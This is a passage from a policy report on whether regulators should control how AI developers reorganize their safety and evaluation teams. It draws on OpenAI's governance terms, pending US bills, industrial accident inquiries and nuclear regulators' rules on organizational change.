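OpenAI has further obligations that no competitor shares. It began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have challenged the restructuring. Both let it proceed on conditions. Delaware's Kathy Jennings listed hers in a statement of no objection, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

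The terms protect the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors separate from the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI staff. The committee must remain a committee of the nonprofit's board. It oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI and can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's, and may attend the corporation's board meetings as an observer. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

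OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. That duty would almost certainly apply if OpenAI tried to move the committee to the corporation's board or take away its power to stop a release. It is unlikely to apply to staff teams, because "corporate governance" ordinarily refers to directors, board committees and control of the company. OpenAI could close a department of evaluators without changing any of these.

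The committee still depends on those evaluators. Its members are directors, and they need employees or outside testers to tell them what a model can do. If the testing is poor, the committee can halt a release but has little reason to do so. The terms secure that power but leave management in charge of producing the evidence the committee needs to use it.

Because the committee oversees safety practices, it has a basis for questioning a proposed reorganization, and it could refuse to clear the next model until it had satisfactory answers. That may be the strongest check on a reorganization that any of these instruments provides. But OpenAI's own directors hold this power and can choose not to use it, and the terms give neither state a vote on the outcome.

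### The federal bills of 2026

The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The bill would license private verifiers, whose assessments would cover how developers organize safety work. Each "very large" developer would have to hire one to assess continually whether the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. A verifier in regular contact with a company could look into a reorganization within weeks, and might hear about it beforehand. It would also understand the work better than an official reading a revised framework. The value of its assessment would depend heavily on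 how frank it was about a client that pays it.

The government's own power under the bill applies to models. According to a summary from the legislative tracker BillTrack50, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Dissolving a testing team would hardly meet that standard. Nobody would be likely to know whether a model was dangerous, and an official cannot easily prove imminent danger from missing tests.

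Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, offers less on this point. It would also require third parties to assess developers' models and practices. However, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. An evaluator selling on those terms would not press a client very hard about why its testers had left. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators.

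Anthropic has said it will revise the draft. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft translated the company's existing proposals and did not include everything it would like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). A later version could therefore cover safety staff in more detail.

Hashim reports that both bills would also override California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. New York would probably lose the chance to add safety functions to its registration form. Anthropic's draft would not create a similar option, because it would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Even if neither bill passes, a presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome,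 and DWT thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

A rule about safety teams would fit better in the charter that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar propose, since the charter could include conditions on how its holder is run.

### Timing and power to stop a change

No AI law or code in the table requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before reorganizing a safety team. The terms OpenAI accepted do not require it either, and published accounts of the two federal bills describe no such rule. Where officials can intervene, they can penalize a developer for breaking a promise or act against a model.

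| Instrument | What triggers a duty or review | Who learns, and when | Power to stop the reorganization |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Material modification of the published framework | The public, within 30 days afterwards | None, though a court can temporarily block retaliation against an employee |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Material modification of the published framework | The public, within 30 days afterwards | None |
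| EU Code of Practice, for developers that sign | Update to the framework, including its allocation of responsibility | The AI Office, within five business days of the company confirming the update | None, though the Commission can later require safeguards or recall a model |
| Attorney general terms, for OpenAI only | Significant change in corporate governance, which probably excludes staff teams | Delaware's attorney general, in advance | None for the states, though OpenAI's board committee can halt a release |
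| FRONTIER Act, pending | Continuing assessment of governance and risk monitoring | A licensed verifier, during its work | None described, though the Commerce Secretary could suspend a dangerous model |
| Anthropic's draft bill, under revision | Assessment of the developer's practices | A self-certified evaluator, during its work | None described, though a court could block a dangerous model |

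## Evidence that reorganizing safety functions can cause harm

Giving a regulator power to stop a reorganization makes sense only if weakening a safety function makes serious harm more likely. No reporting on AI developers traces an accident to closing a safety team, so the best evidence comes from older industries. Investigators of a refinery explosion, a military aircraft fire and the loss of a space shuttle all blamed the organizations involved as well as the equipment.

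### The Texas City refinery

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a unit after maintenance had pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without drawing any off. The tower's gauge showed the liquid level falling, and a separate alarm failed to sound. The tower overflowed, relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud. A diesel truck idling nearby probably ignited it. Everyone who died was in or near temporary office trailers.

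*Refinery Explosion and Fire* (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2007) describes how safety oversight changed after BP's 1999 merger with Amoco, which had owned the refinery. Amoco had a central group for process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases) that reported to a senior vice president. BP disbanded the group, divided its work among business units and relied on voluntary committees to share good practice. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former US secretary of state James Baker, concluded that BP's structure produced "a number of weak process safety voices" with no influence over strategy.

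BP also told its refineries to cut costs by 25%. Texas City reduced its central training staff from 28 to eight. Merritt (2007), the Board's chair, told Congress that the refinery went from two control-room operators for the unit and a neighbouring one to a single operator in 1999, and gave the remaining operator a third unit in 2001. BP estimated that running all three in normal conditions took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift. On the day of the explosion, the operator was also managing a startup and had worked 29 days in a row. The supervisor who knew the unit had left for a family emergency, and nobody else with experience of the unit took over.

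A second operator might have noticed that liquid was going in and none was coming out. BP's internal reviews in 1999 and 2001 had recommended having two operators during startups, but managers never applied the recommendation to this part of the unit.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) attributed the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery to "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels" of the company. It concluded that the explosion would have been less likely if BP had reviewed the safety effects of changes to its personnel, policies and organization, and it recommended that the federal workplace safety agency require such reviews. The conclusion about reviews needs some qualification, because BP did review the staffing changes but ignored the findings, and a review helps only if somebody can make managers act on it.

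Some of the problems began before the merger and before the central process safety group was disbanded. In 1997 Amoco replaced the vent stack with another that also had no flare to burn off escaping vapour, a design the Board called antiquated and unsafe. Amoco's own standards called for a flare or similar equipment whenever it made major modifications. The central group still existed then but did not prevent the mistake. Amoco had also been cutting maintenance for years before the merger. The evidence is therefore strongest for the cuts in operators and training, which bear directly on what went wrong that day. Disbanding the central group probably made it easier for managers to neglect process safety, but its connection to the explosion is much less direct.

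BP agreed that the accident was preventable. But after the Board released preliminary findings, a spokesman said the company did not understand the basis for some of the Board's comments, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*.

### The Nimrod aircraft

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft whose design was nearly 40 years old, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, explained in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (2013) that fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe. The inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), devotes a chapter to the Ministry of Defence's reorganizations, titled "Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)".

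The changes began with a defence review in 1998. The ministry ordered its logistics organization to cut costs by 20% over about five years. It also regrouped staff from specialisms into project teams, each responsible for an aircraft's budget, availability and safety.

In 2000 the ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the Royal Air Force, who had been responsible for the airworthiness of every fleet. While the post existed, auditors examined how engineering teams made decisions, and the chief engineer personally questioned the officers in charge of each aircraft type. One former official recalled that you "would get skinned alive" for not knowing the state of your fleet. The questioning sessions ended when the post was abolished, and full audits did not properly resume until late 2005. The leader of the Nimrod team reported to a navigator, then a supply officer, then a pilot. His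 formal letter of responsibilities listed airworthiness last in its 31 paragraphs.

The failed check was the safety case, a documented argument that an aircraft is safe, based on a search for everything that could go wrong. Contractors did much of the work on it for the Nimrod team between 2001 and early 2005, but neither they nor the team found the danger that later destroyed the aircraft. Haddon-Cave found that the team's leader and its senior engineer were preoccupied with savings and contracts, and had left the safety case to a manager who lacked oversight. Auditors who reviewed the team in those years looked mostly at its procedures. In February 2004 they called its safety management system "comprehensive and robust".

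Haddon-Cave judged that organizational failures were "a significant causal factor", though he also criticized individuals by name. He listed ten ways the ministry had weakened its airworthiness system but conceded that it was difficult to identify the effect of any one of them.

Some of these changes came too late to have caused the faulty safety case. The ministry removed a layer of senior oversight above the team leader in April 2005, after the team had finished the document. That change may have removed a later chance to find the error. The loss of the chief engineer and the full audits came early enough to have contributed to it.

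A critic's website, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, argues that the failures began before 1998 and that Haddon-Cave disregarded evidence of this. The source is partisan, but the point is fair. In July 1998 an airworthiness team found low staffing and declining experience in the Nimrod force, and officials dismissed its warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The later reorganizations seem to have worsened an existing weakness.

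### The space shuttle Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing about a minute after launch, and hot gas entered through the damage during re-entry. Engineers had asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

NASA had cut government and contractor staff on the shuttle program from about 30,000 in 1993 to about 17,500 in 2002. The Columbia accident board's summary, published by Spaceflight Now, lists years of tight resources and schedule pressure among the causes, along with a habit of relying on past success instead of sound engineering. Foam had broken off on earlier flights without destroying a shuttle, and managers had come to treat the problem as a maintenance issue.

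NASA still had a safety organization. Its staff attended the meetings where managers discussed the foam, but did little to challenge them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* found that shuttle safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do it. Safety staff also depended on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check.

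The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered NASA's culture and structure as important a cause of the shuttle's loss as the foam that struck its wing. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported that the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, described the organizational cause as the loss of NASA's "system of checks and balances". The board recommended an independent engineering authority.

The Columbia disaster is fairly weak evidence that closing a safety team causes accidents, because NASA had not closed one. It is much better evidence that safety teams need organizational independence, meaning enough authority, and enough distance from cost and schedule pressure, to raise a safety problem and get it acted on. An official who checked only whether NASA employed safety staff would have missed the lack of independence.

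### Twitter after the takeover

Twitter was already under a regulator's supervision when it lost much of its safety staff. In May 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million to settle allegations that it had targeted advertising using phone numbers and email addresses collected for account security. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered it to run a privacy and security programme and submit to outside assessments.

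Elon Musk bought Twitter on October 27, 2022, and dismissed about half its staff within roughly a week. On November 10 the heads of privacy, information security and compliance resigned.

In a September 2023 court filing, Justice Department lawyers cited testimony from former employees that layoffs and resignations had left some of the programme's controls with no owner. A control is a safeguard, such as a limit on who can see users' private data, and its owner is the person who makes sure it works. After the owner leaves, the rule can remain in the company's documents with nobody checking whether anyone follows it. Witnesses also said Twitter had relaunched its paid subscription, Twitter Blue, too quickly to complete its normal security and privacy review. Impostors bought verification badges and posed as well-known companies, and Twitter suspended sales within days.

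The filing gives one side of a dispute. The company, by then renamed X, accused the FTC of harassment and asked the court to end the order, which a judge refused to do in November 2023. In one case, a safeguard still worked because some of the people who understood it had stayed. Musk had told staff to give outside writers full access to the company's systems. The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, later wrote to Congress that long-serving security employees intervened to limit that access, which prevented a likely breach of the order.

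Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, used its legal powers to obtain staff numbers from X. It published them in January 2024.

| X's safety staff worldwide | Before the takeover | May 31, 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Content moderators employed by X | 107 | 51 | −52% |
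| Contracted content moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

The most severe cut was among the engineers who build the systems that detect abuse. X lost four out of five of them, while most of the contractors who review individual posts stayed. A regulator that asked only for total headcount would have seen a much milder change.

X also told the commissioner that it had become 20% slower to respond to reports of hateful posts and 75% slower for direct messages. The staff cuts are the obvious explanation, though X was also changing its rules and readmitting banned users at the time. Slower moderation is also much less serious than the catastrophic harm that an AI licence would aim to prevent. The Twitter case shows that a company can lose safety capacity within weeks despite a binding order, but it is weak evidence of how often such losses lead to disaster.

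### Studies with comparison groups

Researchers have seldom studied the closure of safety teams directly, partly because major accidents are too rare for statistical comparison. Hospitals provide better data on the related question of staffing, because staffing levels vary between them and they record every death. Aiken and colleagues (2014), in *Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries*, analysed about 420,000 surgical patients in 300 hospitals. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with a 7% increase in the odds of dying within 30 days. Part of this association may reflect other advantages of well-staffed hospitals that the researchers could not fully measure.

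An Australian study, *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation* (McHugh and colleagues, 2021), comes closer to an experiment. Queensland set a minimum number of nurses per patient at 27 hospitals in 2016, and the study compared them with 28 others. The odds of death within 30 days fell by 11% at the 27 hospitals and did not change significantly at the others. This is good evidence that cutting frontline staff can kill people. It is weaker evidence about staff who advise or audit, because nurses treat patients directly.

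Evidence from nuclear power, however, suggests that a new owner with an incentive to cut costs can run a plant more safely than the old one. About half of America's commercial reactors passed from regulated utilities to independent companies after states opened up their electricity markets. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at the rest, using measures such as fires and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety improved after the sales, although critics had feared that the new owners would sacrifice it for profit. But federal inspectors supervised all these reactors throughout, so the result does not show what the same incentives would do without them.

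### How far accident reports can be trusted

In *Organisational Change Management*, Tait and Whitehead (2017) reviewed six accidents, including the Nimrod fire, and found that poorly managed organizational change preceded all of them. At the Tokaimura nuclear fuel plant in Japan, a 1998 restructuring increased a special crew's workload and introduced night shifts. The crew then lost its most experienced member to ill health. In September 1999, the inexperienced workers who remained were under pressure to finish quickly. They poured uranium solution directly into the wrong tank and set off a nuclear chain reaction.

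Reviews of this kind cover only accidents, so they cannot show how often a reorganization leads to one. Suppose 600 of 1,000 plants reorganize, and one plant in every 200 has a serious accident whether it reorganizes or not. Three of the five accidents will follow a reorganization. Investigators will probably find mistakes in all three reorganizations, since few reorganizations are free of them, even though reorganizing did not change the accident rate.

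Judging from these cases, the evidence may leave out many harmless reorganizations. After its mergers, BP ran five North American refineries with the same decentralized approach to safety, and the disaster happened at one of them. The refineries were not identical, though, as the leader of at least one considered the 25% cost cut unsafe and refused to carry it out in full. In Britain, the National Audit Office (2007) found that the ministry had reorganized support for its Tornado and Harrier jets during the same period as the Nimrod's, at significantly lower cost. The audit examined spending, so it does not establish that those changes were safe, but nobody held an inquiry into them like the one into the Nimrod.

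Investigators also know which warning came true, so they can easily overrate how clear it looked at the time. The auditors who praised the Nimrod team in 2004 did not have this hindsight.

Years without an accident are poor evidence of safety, as the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel warned. If a reorganization triples the yearly chance of a disaster from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000, the company will most likely still go decades without one. At BP's Texas City refinery, a low rate of personal injuries reassured executives while the condition of the plant got worse.

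The selection problem weakens claims about frequency more than it weakens detailed causal accounts. At Texas City, where a reorganization preceded the explosion, investigators identified a missing operator, a task that operator would have done, and earlier reviews that had asked for the post. That reasoning would hold even if a thousand other plants had cut operators without incident. The link between the Nimrod's missing chief engineer and its faulty safety case is weaker, because a chief engineer might also have missed the hot pipe.

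These cases are even weaker evidence about AI developers. A refinery operator can prevent an explosion by closing a valve, whereas an AI evaluator produces information that somebody else must use. AI evaluators most resemble NASA's safety staff and the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case, who also looked for hazards and advised others. Long-term alignment research has no obvious equivalent in any of the cases. AI developers also lack the decades of engineering experience that refineries use to judge which posts are essential, so they may find it harder to tell a harmless cut from a dangerous one.

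Even with these limitations, the evidence supports examining a reorganization closely when it removes the only people performing a check, takes away expertise that the remaining staff lack, or puts those who assess a risk under managers who gain from ignoring it. An AI developer that moved its testers into a product group would need to show that none of these had happened, and listing the testers on a new organization chart would not be enough. The evidence does not justify assuming that a merger of teams is dangerous, and it does not yield a probability that a given reorganization will cause harm. The US nuclear regulator, which has far more operating experience to draw on, also considers such effects impossible to calculate.

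## Approval when commitments are reduced: the US nuclear rule

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses power reactors in the United States, must approve some reorganizations before they go ahead. The operator compares its plan with a document that the NRC has already accepted, and needs approval if the plan would commit it to less than the document does. This test does not involve calculating the reorganization's effect on safety.

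The rule is section 50.54(a) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.54(a)). It covers a reactor's quality assurance programme, so it mostly affects people whose job is to check other people's work.

### Quality assurance and the accepted description

Quality assurance means the planned actions that give adequate confidence that a part of the plant will work when needed. If a plant replaces a valve in its emergency cooling system, quality assurance would include confirming that the supplier can make the valve to specification, having someone other than the installer inspect the work, and auditing the records later. The plant could generate electricity for years without these checks, but a faulty valve might then go unnoticed until an emergency.

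The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a set of rules proposed in July 2026, traces the requirement to 1970. Reactors were becoming more complex, and near misses had shown the need for formal checks on design and construction. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, responded with 18 criteria known as Appendix B.

A company applying for a licence must describe how its programme will meet these criteria. The description typically sets out who is responsible for what and which technical standards the company will follow. It is part of the safety analysis report, which explains why the plant is safe. Once the NRC accepts the description, the statements in it become commitments, and it is the baseline for judging later changes.

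### How an operator makes a change

An operator that has committed to auditing its suppliers every year can switch to auditing them twice a year and tell the NRC in its next periodic update. If it wants to audit them every other year, it is proposing a reduction in commitment, because it would be committing to less than the NRC accepted.

The operator must then send the NRC every affected page of the description. In a covering letter, it must identify the change, give the reason for it, and explain why the revised programme would still satisfy Appendix B and the commitments the NRC accepted earlier. The operator cannot make the change until the NRC accepts it.

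However, the NRC can accept a change by not responding. Under the text in the NRC's *Changes to Quality Assurance Programs* (1999), a change counts as accepted once the agency accepts it by letter or 60 days after the operator submits it, whichever is earlier. The period is still 60 days.

The US rule is therefore weaker than strict prior approval and, as under call-in, a slow regulator can let a harmful change through. But the operator has to justify the change at the outset, whereas under call-in it might have to do so only if the regulator intervened.

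The rule has no provision for extending the 60-day deadline, so a reviewer with doubts has to raise them quickly. William Travers, then the NRC's senior staff official, told the commissioners that complicated reviews could take several months of staff time (Travers (1998), in *Partial Granting of Petition for Rulemaking Submitted by the Nuclear Energy Institute*).

### The 1983 rule and the industry's objections

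The NRC adopted the rule in January 1983 after learning that some operators had changed their programmes without telling it. In a few cases the new programme no longer complied with the regulations. The agency feared that unreported changes could allow serious defects in the design, construction or operation of a plant, but it did not claim that any change had already caused an accident.

Operators and the NRC then spent years arguing about what counted as a reduction. In June 1995 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, petitioned for a different test. Norry (1995) circulated the petition to NRC staff in *Petition for Rulemaking (PRM-50-62) by the Nuclear Energy Institute*. NEI complained that reviewers sometimes demanded approval for any change to the programme, however little it affected safety. Its examples included having a different level of management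 approve a procedure, adopting a newer national standard, and changing the company organization described in the original plan.

NEI estimated that these reviews cost the industry more than $1 million a year, not counting the NRC's own costs and fees. It was more concerned that operators sometimes hesitated to improve their programmes because reviewers might treat an improvement as a reduction. This is plausible, since an operator that replaced four routine audits with two deeper ones would probably have a better programme but would be doing only half the audits it had promised. The petition gave no example of an abandoned improvement, so it is hard to know how often this happened.

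The direct cost was small. NEI later surveyed operators and found that complying with the rule cost $3,000 to $45,000 per reactor per year. Its industry totals imply about 110 reactors, so $1 million a year is roughly $9,000 per reactor. The NRC counted 45 requests to approve reductions in one year, or about two for every five reactors.

Eleven letters from NEI and reactor operators supported the petition. Six members of the public, two of whom worked in the nuclear field, opposed it. Some thought that ageing plants needed more quality assurance, and one argued that the industry wanted to save money by eliminating safety jobs. Another objection was that the NRC had no good indicators of whether a programme had got worse after a change. That was a serious problem for NEI's proposal, because an agency that stops checking changes in advance needs a way to notice the bad ones later.

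The NRC agreed that the rule was too strict about minor changes. In February 1999 it published an amendment listing six kinds of change that would no longer count as reductions in commitment.

| Change that needs no approval | Main limit |
|---|---|
| Adopting a newer quality assurance standard | The NRC must have approved the standard |
| Using an alternative or exception that the NRC has already approved | The NRC's reasons must also apply to this plant |
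| Replacing specific job titles with generic ones | The title must make the job's function clear |
| Replacing a detailed organization chart with a generic chart or text | Authority and responsibilities must remain clear |
| Deleting text that repeats official guides or standards | The operator must still be committed to those guides or standards |
| Reorganizing | Quality assurance staff must keep their authority and independence |

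Travers estimated that only 10% to 25% of programme changes would fall into these categories.

### Independence and the organization chart

The sixth exemption matters most for reorganizations. It lets an operator reorganize without approval if the people responsible for quality assurance "continue to have the requisite authority and organizational freedom", including enough independence from cost and schedule when either conflicts with safety.

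The NRC used "organizational freedom" to mean that staff can identify quality problems, promote solutions and verify that the solutions are carried out. They also need to report to a high enough level of management. The agency considered it particularly important to separate the people who do a job from those who verify it, especially in auditing, inspection and procurement.

An operator that moves its inspectors from headquarters to the plant probably needs no approval if they can still refuse to approve bad work and they report to a senior manager who is not responsible for finishing maintenance on time. But if they report to the maintenance manager, who has promised to restart the reactor by Friday, the exemption should not apply, even if the inspectors and their titles stay the same. The rule lets the operator reorganize as long as its inspectors remain independent.

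The Columbia disaster suggests that the exemption is right to protect auditors' authority and freedom. It would do less to prevent cuts like BP's at Texas City, because it sets no minimum number of staff. An operator could halve its team of auditors without approval if its description promised nothing about their number or workload and the remaining auditors kept their independence. Appendix B would still apply, so the NRC could object later that the team was too small to do its job.

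The operator also decides whether the exemption applies. The executive who wants to move the inspectors may be the one who judges whether they will have "sufficient" independence, and the NRC may not hear about the move until the next periodic update. It is easy to check who the inspectors report to and who sets their budget, but harder to tell whether their new manager will discourage them from delaying a restart.

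Another difficulty is that the exemptions for generic titles and charts let an operator make its baseline less specific. An operator could replace "Director of Nuclear Quality" with "the manager responsible for quality assurance" and then rename the post as often as it liked. This saves pointless paperwork, but a company could use the same technique to make its promises vague, as developers can under California's AI law. To guard against this, the NRC requires the post's function and place in the organization to stay the same, unless the change meets the conditions of the sixth exemption.

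### Why the NRC refused a risk test

NEI had asked for much more than six exemptions. It wanted the NRC to treat changes to quality assurance like changes to equipment, which come under a different rule, 10 CFR 50.59. At the time, an operator could alter its equipment without approval unless the change did one of the following:

- altered the technical specifications in the licence;
- made a known type of accident more likely or more serious;
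- created the possibility of a different type of accident;
- reduced the margin of safety.

NEI argued that a regulator should judge a change by its effect on safety, not by whether it departs from an earlier commitment. This is the best argument against the commitment test, which can require approval for a harmless change and miss a dangerous one that breaks no commitment. If the NRC could tell which reorganizations raised the risk of an accident, it would do better to control only those.

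The NRC replied that the effect of changes to organizational responsibilities or training "cannot be determined with any degree of certainty". By contrast, when an operator replaces a pump, engineers can work out how the change affects the availability of safety equipment. NEI had not proposed a way to assess organizational or training changes, and the NRC's staff knew of no measured correlation between parts of a quality assurance programme and how well equipment performed. Travers acknowledged that nobody had determined how much each control contributed to safety, although the staff judged the contribution to be positive.

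NEI said operators already used the equipment test for changes to procedures and programmes, and it supplied draft guidance for applying the test to quality assurance. The NRC found that the guidance relied too heavily on methods designed for hardware. It was also concerned that NEI had classed some changes as administrative and unrelated to safety.

The two tests can give different results when nobody can measure how a change affects risk. Under a risk test, an operator needs approval only if a change increases the risk. If nobody can measure an increase, the operator can conclude in good faith that there isn't one and go ahead. Travers warned that operators could then make changes with serious consequences without approval, such as reducing inspectors' independence. Under the commitment test, the same change would go to the NRC if it reduced a commitment, which can be checked by comparing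 the old and new descriptions, without estimating accident risk.

The NRC's reviewers cannot calculate the effect of a reorganization either, so they have to judge the change against Appendix B, official guidance and industry standards. The commitment test does not solve this problem, but it gives the decision to someone who will not benefit from the savings.

The NRC's own staff did not consider the test ideal either. Travers wrote that it had worked well since 1983 but was "no longer an appropriate criterion", because the industry had learned which parts of a programme mattered most. The staff considered asking instead whether a change made the programme less effective, as the NRC did for security plans, but expected this to lead to the same arguments about definitions.

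They preferred a second, voluntary rule that would let an operator change its programme without approval as long as it continued to meet Appendix B and related requirements. In return, the operator would monitor the programme's performance and correct any problems. This might have answered the public's complaint about missing indicators, but the NRC and the industry would first have had to agree on what to measure.

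The NRC's *Changes to Quality Assurance Programs* (2000) explains that participants at a workshop that June acknowledged how much the six exemptions had already reduced their burden. NEI withdrew the rest of its petition, and the NRC dropped the second rule. The industry had first asked to abolish the commitment test, but then decided that a milder version was acceptable. This suggests that disputes over minor changes had caused much of the trouble, even though Travers expected the exemptions to cover only a minority of changes.

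### Part 53 and the proposals of 2026

In March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, a new set of rules for commercial nuclear plants that is meant to suit many kinds of reactor and uses the same commitment test. *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), has the same six exemptions and the same 60-day period for operating plants. This is some evidence that the NRC still finds the test workable, though an agency may also copy an old rule because nobody has objected to it lately.

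Part 53 has a different test for emergency plans. An operator must apply for a licence amendment to make any change that reduces its ability to perform an emergency planning function, such as one needed to respond to a release of radiation. The provision does not treat 60 days of silence from the regulator as acceptance. For any change made without approval, the operator must keep a supporting analysis. The test is attractive for AI because it concerns what an organization can do rather than what it has written down. But the operator still has to judge its own capability, and emergency drills give it evidence that an AI developer may not have.

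In July 2026 the NRC proposed a voluntary alternative to Appendix B, called Appendix T. Critics had described Appendix B's 1970 criteria as inflexible, poorly suited to software and out of step with international standards. Only applicants building a copy of a design that already operates commercially could use Appendix T, and they could match the amount of checking to each component's importance to safety. People who independently assess the programme would still need authority and freedom from their own management.

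The proposal would keep the existing test in 50.54(a) and add requirements for plants using Appendix T. Those plants would have to follow the quality management system described in their safety reports, and a new paragraph, 50.54(a)(5), would require them to get NRC approval before changing it. The NRC's explanation describes no change to the commitment test for plants that stay under Appendix B, and no exception in the new paragraph for changes that leave commitments intact. Without such an exception, a plant that chose the "streamlined" option could need approval more often than one that stayed under Appendix B.

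The same proposal would let operators use risk calculations, such as the estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core, to show that an equipment change needs no approval. The NRC did not propose extending this to changes in quality assurance, so it still treats the two kinds of change separately, even though the president ordered it to overhaul its regulations and its risk models are much better than they were in 1999.

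These changes are not final. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in July that the commissioners would review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In September, the agency proposed another broad set of changes, which would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The rules for existing plants could therefore change again.

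### What the rule implies for AI

The NRC's reason for rejecting a risk test applies even more strongly to AI. Nuclear engineers know a lot about how often pumps and valves fail and how those failures can lead to an accident. Nobody has comparable data on how a model escapes its developer's control, let alone on how much moving twenty evaluators to another department would change the odds. If an AI developer needed approval only for reorganizations that measurably increased the risk of catastrophe, it would rarely have to apply. A regulator could still roughly judge how serious the consequences of a badly managed change might be, as Britain's nuclear regulator asks operators to do.

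The commitment test avoids the calculation but needs a firm baseline to compare the change with. A reactor operator has to address 18 criteria, and the NRC can reject an incomplete description. No equivalent list exists for AI evaluation or for research into controlling advanced models. Without one, developers would have a strong incentive to promise as little as possible. The regulator's best opportunity to insist on specific commitments would be before it granted the licence, when the developer still needed its agreement.

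Specific commitments can also go out of date. In 1999 most reactor operators' programmes were still tied to quality standards from the late 1970s, which is partly why the NRC made it easier to adopt newer ones. AI testing changes much faster. A developer that had promised to run a particular test on every model might need permission to drop it a few months later because every new model was getting full marks. Promises to maintain a function, and to protect the people performing it from pressure over cost and launch dates, would last longer than promises to use a particular method.

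The sixth exemption is therefore the most useful part of the rule to borrow, but an AI version would also need to cover resources. A reactor inspector with enough authority can do a lot with a torch and a set of drawings, while an AI evaluator may need expensive chips, access to unreleased models and several colleagues with rare skills. A developer could leave its evaluators fully independent and still make their work impossible by cutting their computing budget.

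## Approval by safety significance: the British nuclear licence condition

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) controls reorganizations according to the harm they could do. The operator of a nuclear site must judge how serious the result would be if it designed or carried out a change badly. The most serious changes need ONR's agreement, while the operator can usually make minor ones and record them. The British rule covers everyone whose work could affect nuclear safety, from maintenance crews to the board, whereas the US rule protects commitments about quality assurance.

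### The six clauses

The rule is Licence Condition 36, the last of the standard conditions that ONR attaches to every nuclear site licence. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) sets out its six clauses on a single page.

Clause 1 requires the licensee to provide and maintain enough money and people to operate the site safely. Clause 2 requires it to make and implement adequate "arrangements" for controlling any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety. These arrangements are the licensee's own written procedures, which specify who may propose a change, who checks it and when ONR is notified.

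Clauses 3 and 4 let ONR require the licensee to submit any part of the procedures for approval, and the licensee cannot alter an approved part without further approval. Under clause 5, the procedures must classify changes by their safety significance and require documents justifying the safety of each change. These documents go to ONR "where appropriate". Under clause 6, ONR can direct the licensee to halt a change, and the licensee cannot restart it without ONR's consent.

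The condition combines a standing duty to have enough people with a duty to control organizational changes. Clause 2 applies "without prejudice" to clause 1, so a licensee that has followed its change procedure can still be in breach if it ends up with too few people.

None of the clauses explicitly requires a licensee to get permission to reorganize. The licensee's procedures contain that requirement because ONR expects them to.

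### Dounreay and British Energy

In May 1998 a digger cut a power cable at Dounreay, a nuclear site in the far north of Scotland, and part of the site lost power for 16 hours. The nuclear and environmental regulators audited the site's safety management under terms of reference that included the effects of handing work to contractors (Hansard, 1998). They made 143 recommendations, according to The Irish Times' *`Chronic problems' at nuclear plant*.

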